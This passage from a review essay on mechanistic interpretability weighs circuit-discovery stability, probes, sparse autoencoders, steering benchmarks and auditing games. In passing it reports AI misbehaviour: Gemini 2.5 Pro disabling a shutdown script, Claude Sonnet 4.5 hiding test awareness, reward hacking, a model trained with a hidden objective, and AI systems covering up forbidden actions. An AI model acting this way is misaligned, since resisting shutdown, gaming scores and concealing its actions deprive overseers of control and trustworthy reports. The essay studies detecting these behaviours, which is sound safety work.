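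Mahale anticipated this objection and used Cohen's kappa to measure whether circuits succeeded and failed on the same prompts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right was almost no help in predicting which ones another got right. Mahale concludes that the circuits can't be interchangeable.

The two results conflict less than this suggests. Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, while Mahale mostly changed the method. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits got only about half the prompts right. Two badly damaged copies of the same mechanism could easily fail on different prompts. Kappa was also below 0.05 among Mahale's largest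 circuits, but these were right about 95 per cent of the time, which left few errors to compare.

A fairer test would calculate kappa only for circuits that reproduce most of the model's behaviour, and would also vary the method on the copying task. Until someone does this, how often different methods find the same mechanism is an open question. Both studies show that a connection's absence from a single published circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

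### Circuits as estimates from a sample

Researchers search for circuits using a sample of prompts, so they could report a margin of error, as pollsters do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how large that margin would be. When they patched every connection in GPT-2 Small on every prompt, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half the mean effect. With edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects quickly, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

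A circuit either includes a connection or leaves it out. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 1.0 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 1.2 across prompts, and the circuit has room for only one. In a sample of 100 prompts, the weaker connection will have the larger measured average about 28 per cent of the time, if the two effects vary independently. Two analysts with different samples could then report different circuits even if they did everything else the same way.

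To measure the effect on whole circuits, the researchers drew 100 new datasets by resampling their original prompts and repeated the search on each. The overlap between circuits averaged 0.56 over three tasks and three models. It was 0.79 when they generated fresh prompts instead.

Changing the settings could have much larger effects. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one variant of the search gave a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit for the task was only 0.086. Size is a factor here too, because this circuit had ten connections and the typical one had 28, which limited the overlap to 0.36 at most. On the indirect object task, the same model's circuits had between three and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so their instability isn't surprising.

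The researchers distinguish instability from non-identifiability. More prompts or more precise measurements can stabilize an unstable estimate, but no amount of data would help an analyst choose between the 85 circuits for XOR, because all of them already give the right answer every time.

### Consistent across prompts, specific to a task

A circuit for a whole task also hides differences between prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, using six tasks and five models. Each prompt's circuit contained the highest-scoring 10 per cent of units, and the task's circuit contained the units that appeared for at least half the prompts. They call a circuit consistent if the same units recur from prompt to prompt, and specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit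 does.

| Units | Share of a prompt's circuit that recurs in most prompts (median) | Extra loss of accuracy on the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Heads and blocks recurred reliably, but mostly because every task used them. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were entire MLP blocks. Neurons were much more specific to particular tasks, but few recurred often enough to characterise a task. In the same analysis of Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder latents behaved much like neurons.

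Addition was an exception. Removing the heads and blocks found only in its circuit reduced the models' accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. So a circuit made of large components can be specific to a task, but researchers have to test this by removing the circuit while the model does unrelated tasks, which most circuit studies don't do.

The researchers also compared two ways of scoring the components. The circuits that the two methods produced for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one method produced for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. An analyst who saw only a circuit's heads and blocks could therefore learn more about the scoring method than about the task.

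### One circuit that combines two mechanisms

Makou and colleagues found several circuits for what seems to be one mechanism. The reverse can also happen. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed simple sums with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the model with everything ablated:

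| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit fails on the other task's prompts, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. The circuit from the mixed prompts scores well on both tasks. Ninety-eight per cent of its connections also appear in at least one of the separate circuits, so it is mostly a combination of the two, but this cannot be inferred from its high score.

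The same thing can happen less visibly within what looks like one task. Rai and colleagues wrote several versions of four standard tasks, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three, and tested whether a circuit for one version worked on another. Of the 136 pairs of versions, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for naming the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that question, but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

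Some of these failures may come from unstable searches rather than different mechanisms. The researchers allowed for noise by resampling the test prompts, but this doesn't measure how much a circuit would change if they resampled the prompts used to find it. The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the best candidates for real differences in mechanism.

The proposed solution is to group prompts by which connections matter for each one, then search for a circuit in each group. This mostly separated the two versions in all seven of those pairs. In the other pairs, the circuits from these groups weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The method can suggest that a task contains several mechanisms, but it can't confirm it.

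### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparently significant brain activity. They did this to demonstrate an error in standard practice. When researchers test thousands of small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, some regions will appear to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the warning to neural networks, because many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. For example, as described earlier, SAE latents from untrained transformers can get good interpretability scores, and flexible maps can match an algorithm to a network with random weights.

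The paper adds an experiment with BERT, Google's 2018 language model. At every layer, linear probes did better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. These probes also beat guessing, and the probes on the real BERT did not do significantly better at any layer. When the task was to predict parts of speech instead, the probes on the real BERT did significantly better than those on the random copies, but only at the middle layers.

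Correcting for the number of tests removes the salmon's apparent brain activity but not this result. A random network still gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. The probe's success is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment in training, though it may have.

The paper turns this comparison into a significance test:

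p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If three of 100 random networks matched the real one, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04. Randomising a single block tests whether that block's training matters, while randomising everything tests whether any training does. Beating a completely random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, and it can't resolve non-identifiability, because an explanation could easily outperform every random network and still be one of thousands that fit the trained one.

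### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can grade a method directly if they know the right answer in advance. One way to know it is to use a compiled transformer, whose weights come from software that translates a hand-written program into a network. These weights are tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on an ordinary model. Another way is to train a network under constraints that make it compute its output with a chosen circuit. Yin and colleagues used 16 such circuits to show that their regression method is about as accurate as edge attribution with integrated gradients.

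Makou and colleagues found no separate mechanisms for common and less common words in the Pythia models, so they checked whether their circuit search could detect separate mechanisms in models known to have them. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised word, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the two tasks relied on different groups of components in six models. The circuit search then found differences in both structure and function, which makes it more credible that it would have detected separate mechanisms in the Pythia models if they existed.

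The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, compares methods on a shared set of tasks. Nobody knows the true circuit in ordinary language models, so the benchmark has to use measures such as faithfulness, which can't reveal a mixture like the one in Rai and colleagues' experiment. Makou and colleagues report that edge attribution with integrated gradients has the best average score on MIB. But when they limited it to circuits as small as ACDC's on their copying task, it recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the accuracy of the models with more than 160 million parameters, while ACDC recovered 79 to 99 per cent. They suggest that scoring connections one by one can select pieces that don't join up. A method that ranks high on a benchmark may therefore do poorly on a new task.

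A benchmark with a known answer can show whether a method finds the intended circuit, but another circuit in the same network might also pass the usual tests, as many did for XOR. The benchmark would be more informative if it also counted how many wrong explanations pass its tests.

### Assumptions, uncertainty and controls

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to follow economists in stating what a causal claim depends on. A paper would have to do five things:

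1. State in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a section of their own.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how sensitive the results are to it, or state what evidence would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For the indirect object circuit, the list would include the claims that the circuit contains every route to the answer, that patching doesn't activate pathways that are usually inactive, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

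None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined had such a section. They report the same for another 30 papers, but the people who classified those saw only abstracts and basic details, so this is weak evidence about the main text. Papers without such a section may still test their assumptions. The original study of the indirect object circuit, for example, tested completeness. Lin and Liu acknowledge that a compulsory section could turn into boilerplate.

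Stating uncertainty would require more computation but less judgement. In their variance analysis, Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating a search on at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. Their own average was 0.56. Mahale proposes accepting a statement for official documentation only if a large enough share of defensible settings produce it. The most common statement about GPT-2 Small came from 41.1 per cent of settings, and even the loosest standard Mahale considered would require 80 per cent. An analyst could raise the share by counting fewer settings as defensible, so other people would need to be able to challenge the list of settings.

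Analysts can also agree on a wrong explanation. In Mahale's test, random circuits with 1,000 or more connections agreed every time because each of them touched every component. A stability score therefore needs a random control, just as a probe's accuracy does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that such controls can take little computation. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold, and shuffling the labels requires no new network. Repeating a whole circuit search on 20 random copies of a large model would still take a lot of computation.

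These checks can't identify the right explanation when several are equally stable and all beat the controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, then looking for interventions where they predict different results. Such interventions can be hard to find. In the XOR network, both algorithms had already passed every test that swapped their intermediate results.

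## Does the pipeline beat simpler methods in practice?

Testing methods on practical tasks avoids some of this disagreement. Analysts may never agree on which of several circuits a model uses, but they can agree on how many harmful requests a classifier caught. Success on a task doesn't prove that an explanation is right, but comparing results shows whether isolating features achieved anything that a simpler method would have missed.

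A comparison is fair only if both methods have the same information and researchers tune both with equal care. Most published comparisons cover only part of the pipeline. They test latents or neurons against simpler ways of reading or changing an activation, and few involve a circuit.

### Detecting a known property

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They hoped that a classifier built from a few SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary linear probe, because latents should represent the concept itself rather than accidental patterns in the training examples. The team's 2025 post *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* tested this on harmful requests, with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) among the unfamiliar data. The linear probe was close to perfect on both familiar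 and unfamiliar data. A classifier with about 20 latents did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, and training the SAE on chat text closed only about half of the gap.

Later that year, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the prediction seems to have been mostly false. They reported similarly poor results on unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model).

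SAE classifiers start at a disadvantage because the encoder computes the latents from the activation, so the latents can't add information and may lose some. An SAE classifier can beat one trained directly on the activations only if the sparse latents make the right rule easier to learn from a limited number of examples.

Some researchers have reported that the pipeline beats simpler methods, but the result can depend on the baseline. Suppose a four-token passage from a film review contains one strongly positive word, and its tokens score 0.1, 3, 0.2 and 0.1 along a direction for positive sentiment. A probe that reads only the last token gets 0.1 and misses the sentiment, while a method that takes the highest score in the passage gets 3. If researchers use the highest score for latents but only the last token for raw activations, the latents will look better even if both use the same direction.

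Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind. Gallifant and colleagues compared SAE classifiers on Gemma models with probes on the last token and got positive results for the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues added a stronger baseline, which learns how much weight to give each token's raw activation, and the SAEs' apparent advantage shrank. In the example above, weights of 0.05, 0.85, 0.05 and 0.05 would give a score of 2.57, nearly as high as the maximum. But both studies examined ways of combining tokens, so this can't be the whole explanation. Settling the dispute would require running both comparisons with the same model, data, selected latents and classifier.

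Neurons have a different advantage in that they need neither a dictionary nor labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activated them, their automated descriptions and the words the Jacobian lens gave for their outputs. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches at spotting harmful text, but they usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples.

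The first comparison is fairer, because keyword search doesn't use labels either. Training a classifier is probably better for someone who already has a few hundred labelled examples. Neurons look more useful for a new kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of yet.

Even companies that want to reverse-engineer whole networks use probes for detection. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. This is a practical use of recorded activations, but it doesn't require knowing how the model produces the signal or what later layers do with it.

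### Steering towards a known target

Wu, Arora and colleagues compared detection and steering methods on Gemma 2 models in *AxBench* (2025). For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning came second. For detection, methods such as difference of means did best. SAEs weren't competitive at either, although the benchmark took its concepts from the labels of published SAE latents. Inaccurate labels may partly explain this, since a latent with the wrong label will steer the model towards a different concept.

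CLaS-Bench (Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering can make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer in a chosen language. Its score combines the language of the answer with its relevance, so a method can't win by producing fluent French that ignores the question. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare the settings behind its two difference-of-means results:

| | Plain direction | SAE direction |
|---|---|---|
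| Averages taken over | Residual-stream activations | SAE latents |
| Selected layer | 20 | 25 |
| Steering strength | 5 | 5 |
| Score | 84.5 | 42.3 |

The plain direction scored twice as high, which is a good reason to prefer it for this task. But the result doesn't show how much of the 42.2-point gap is due to the autoencoder, because the two pipelines differ in more than their units. They used different layers, partly because they had different layers to choose from. The same strength may also produce a larger change in one pipeline than in the other, since one direction may be longer.

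We can work out one thing that an SAE would change even at the same layer. A difference taken over latents has to pass through the decoder before it can steer anything. If researchers keep every latent, the constants cancel and the result is

SAE direction = plain direction − difference in average reconstruction error

For instance, suppose the average activation is (4, 3) on French text and (1, 1) on English text, so the plain direction is (3, 2). If the SAE reconstructs the English average correctly but reconstructs the French average as (3, 2), the decoded direction is (2, 1). The missing (1, 1) may contain part of what makes the model write French. Researchers can also keep only a few latents, which removes more of the direction. Removing part of the direction helps if that part reflects something irrelevant, such as text length, and hurts otherwise.

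Nanda and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0 per cent. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, so the score was no longer evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When a team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey subtracted from its activations a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

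Examining the model's internals clearly helped here where a behavioural test had failed, but the 8 per cent figure needs careful interpretation. Several other steering directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making blackmail more likely, so a model that doesn't mention testing may still be aware of it. The steering might also have caused some of the bad behaviour itself. Nanda and colleagues call it a core difficulty to distinguish such side effects from behaviour that awareness of testing had suppressed.

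Shone and Dunlap found that using a neuron's output vector as a steering direction works about as well as trained methods, even though it needs no training. The AxBench results suggest that a well-written prompt is also worth trying. Prompting isn't always an option, though. For example, a prompt asking a model to forget that it may be in a test has to mention tests.

### When nobody knows what to look for

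All of these tasks start with a named target. Defenders of unsupervised methods argue that such tasks are the wrong test of the methods' value. Researchers can't train a probe for a problem nobody has thought of, they argue, but can search a dictionary's candidate features for surprises. Nanda and colleagues largely agree. They consider SAEs powerful for unsupervised discovery, but would rather build a dataset when they know what they want to study.

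An auditing game from 2025 tests the argument fairly directly. As Anthropic describes it, one group trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever the reward models used in its training were thought to favour, including their known errors. The model had learned 52 such behaviours. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, investigated the model and then had to explain the root cause of one of the behaviours.

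Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had only ordinary API access, failed. The successful teams had training data to search as well as access to the model's internals, so the internals may not explain the whole difference. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a later comparison of eight techniques found data analysis and SAE features the most effective. Keyword searches required knowing what to look for. Asking the model to take on a persona other than the assistant, which needs no access to internals, was also promising.

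SAEs helped here, but so did a much simpler method. The review also notes that the researchers had used synthetic documents to train the objective into the model. This made its cause easier to find than it might be in a real model, where an objective could come from many scattered influences.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents the natural language autoencoders introduced earlier, which describe activations in prose, and had the agents investigate deliberately misaligned models from start to finish. The agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data, which outside auditors will seldom have.

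In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The simplest baseline, reading what the model wrote, can't reveal these unspoken beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported the findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and variations of the prompt. This support is necessary because the descriptions can contain false details and omit real suspicions.

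Some discoveries were accidental. Two researchers supervised by Nanda and colleagues were using SAEs to study hallucinations when they noticed latents that seemed to depend on whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents replaced admissions of ignorance with made-up answers, or produced claims of ignorance in response to simple questions. A probe could have found the same distinction, but only if someone had thought to label examples by whether the model could recall the facts.

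But researchers can sometimes find an unknown cause without unsupervised features, or without examining the model's internals at all. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had caused the behaviour. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

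Shone and Dunlap's work falls somewhere between these cases. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the comparisons to build tools that helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Hiding and removing knowledge can both lower a test score by the same amount, so examining the internals was useful here even though the topic was known in advance.

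The argument for unsupervised methods mostly holds, but in a narrower form. These methods can suggest a target that a labelled dataset would have missed, but they should be compared with other ways of searching, such as reading the model's reasoning or its training data. Once they have suggested a target, a probe or a difference of means can usually replace them.

### Two teams change course

These results help explain why two of the field's leading groups changed their priorities within about a year. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. Under this approach, researchers pick a problem that matters for the safety of very advanced AI, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

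Part of the reason was disappointment. In 2024 the team had judged its SAEs mainly by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Nanda and colleagues say this taught them little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable, because nobody knew how to interpret a smaller but still nonzero error. They also list obstacles described earlier in this report, including self-repair and approximation error that shows no sign of disappearing. Models that reason at length or use tools are harder still to interpret, because an explanation of one forward pass covers only a tiny part of what they do.

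The team also saw new opportunities. Newer models show behaviour worth explaining for its own sake, such as deception and awareness of being tested, and researchers can deliberately train models to have a known fault. The team describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, to be judged by what it achieves on tasks.

Anthropic's team also changed its priorities a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long focused on breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and on research that describes models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

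Lindsey's reasons are mostly about the demand for interpretability. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also expects problems to become harder to catch by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

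This last reason is in tension with the advice to try simple methods first. In the shutdown case, reading the reasoning took little effort and worked, but the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. If later models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, the strongest simple baseline will get weaker, and methods that inspect activations will look better by comparison even if they haven't improved. It is less clear that this favours dictionaries or circuits, since probes inspect activations too.

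### Those who want the whole mechanism

Goodfire has drawn the opposite conclusion from some of the same disappointments. Cammarata thinks that neurons are much more interpretable than the field had assumed, and that the years spent on dictionaries were a detour. In his view, researchers turned to dictionaries because they believed networks were too tangled to study directly. If that belief was wrong, the poor results of SAEs are weak evidence against reverse-engineering in general. He considers its prospects far better than he had feared.

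OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. This is evidence only of demand for the approach. Shone and Dunlap's results are better support for neurons as practical tools, but they concern selected neurons, and people can use a few hundred neurons without having reverse-engineered anything.

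Others object to the pragmatic approach itself. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. The Sonnet 4.5 work gives some support to the first reader's view. Nanda and colleagues use it as their main example, yet it began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They also report that Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a final result, but not especially helpful along the way.

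*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability methods have overhead that competing black-box methods don't, so the work that survives will be whatever scores well, not whatever produces understanding. The post adds that natural language autoencoders do neither, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be made up.

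The worry about incentives seems right to me only where the chosen task ignores understanding.

A task can also test understanding directly. Nanda and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest prompt change that stops a model from deceiving, which is hard to find without some idea of why the model deceives. The verdict on natural language autoencoders is too harsh in one respect, because agents equipped with them beat the baselines.

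### What agents change in the cost

The simple methods need very little data. The direction that worked on Sonnet 4.5 came from two prompts, whereas the dictionary behind the Dallas graph needed activations from about 16 billion tokens. But researchers can reuse one dictionary to study many concepts. Suppose, with invented prices, that training a dictionary costs $100,000, finding a concept in it costs $10, and building a labelled dataset for one concept costs $210. The dictionary then saves $200 per concept and recovers its training cost after 500 concepts, provided it works as well as the datasets would.

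AI agents that carry out research change both sides of this sum. If an agent can write the labelled examples for $30, the saving per concept falls to $20, and the dictionary needs 5,000 concepts to break even. Automation therefore doesn't necessarily favour the longer pipeline. Its effect also varies from step to step:

| Step | What agents make cheaper | What remains expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | Writing and running the code | Computing and storing the activations |
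| Isolating features | Labelling units and searching for relevant ones | Training a dictionary, unless one uses neurons or a published dictionary |
| Finding patterns | Sorting the latents in a graph into groups | Showing that an arrangement recurs |
| Testing causes | Proposing rival hypotheses and writing control prompts | Running many interventions and ruling out unnatural routes |

The saving is clearest in the third step, where GPT-5 mini annotated a graph for about five cents, a task that might take a person one to two hours. For the second step, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built an agent that searches for latents as well as labelling them, which few people would have the patience to do by hand. It records every latent's activation on a set of prompts and groups prompts with similar activations. For each group, it tests which latents are more active there than elsewhere, corrects for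 the number of tests, and discards small differences. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2 to 4.0 per cent of them.

The latents that survived were significantly more active on the intended kind of text, such as a particular language or Python code, than on random text. However, a user who asks for latents about explosives already has a target, so a difference of means would be a natural baseline. The agent can also test a latent by steering with it, but this is optional and by default doesn't affect how the agent ranks explanations, so it can still label latents much faster than anyone can establish what they do.

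Agents have done better when they can measure their success with a score. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. It found fixes for all ten that improved the target benchmarks without making the models less capable. This wasn't interpretability research, but a model with planted misalignment gives an interpretability agent a similar target, because the researchers know what it should find. They have no known answer to check against when they study an ordinary model's reasons, so an agent could run a thousand circuit searches and return a thousand circuits that all pass the tests, even if some are wrong.
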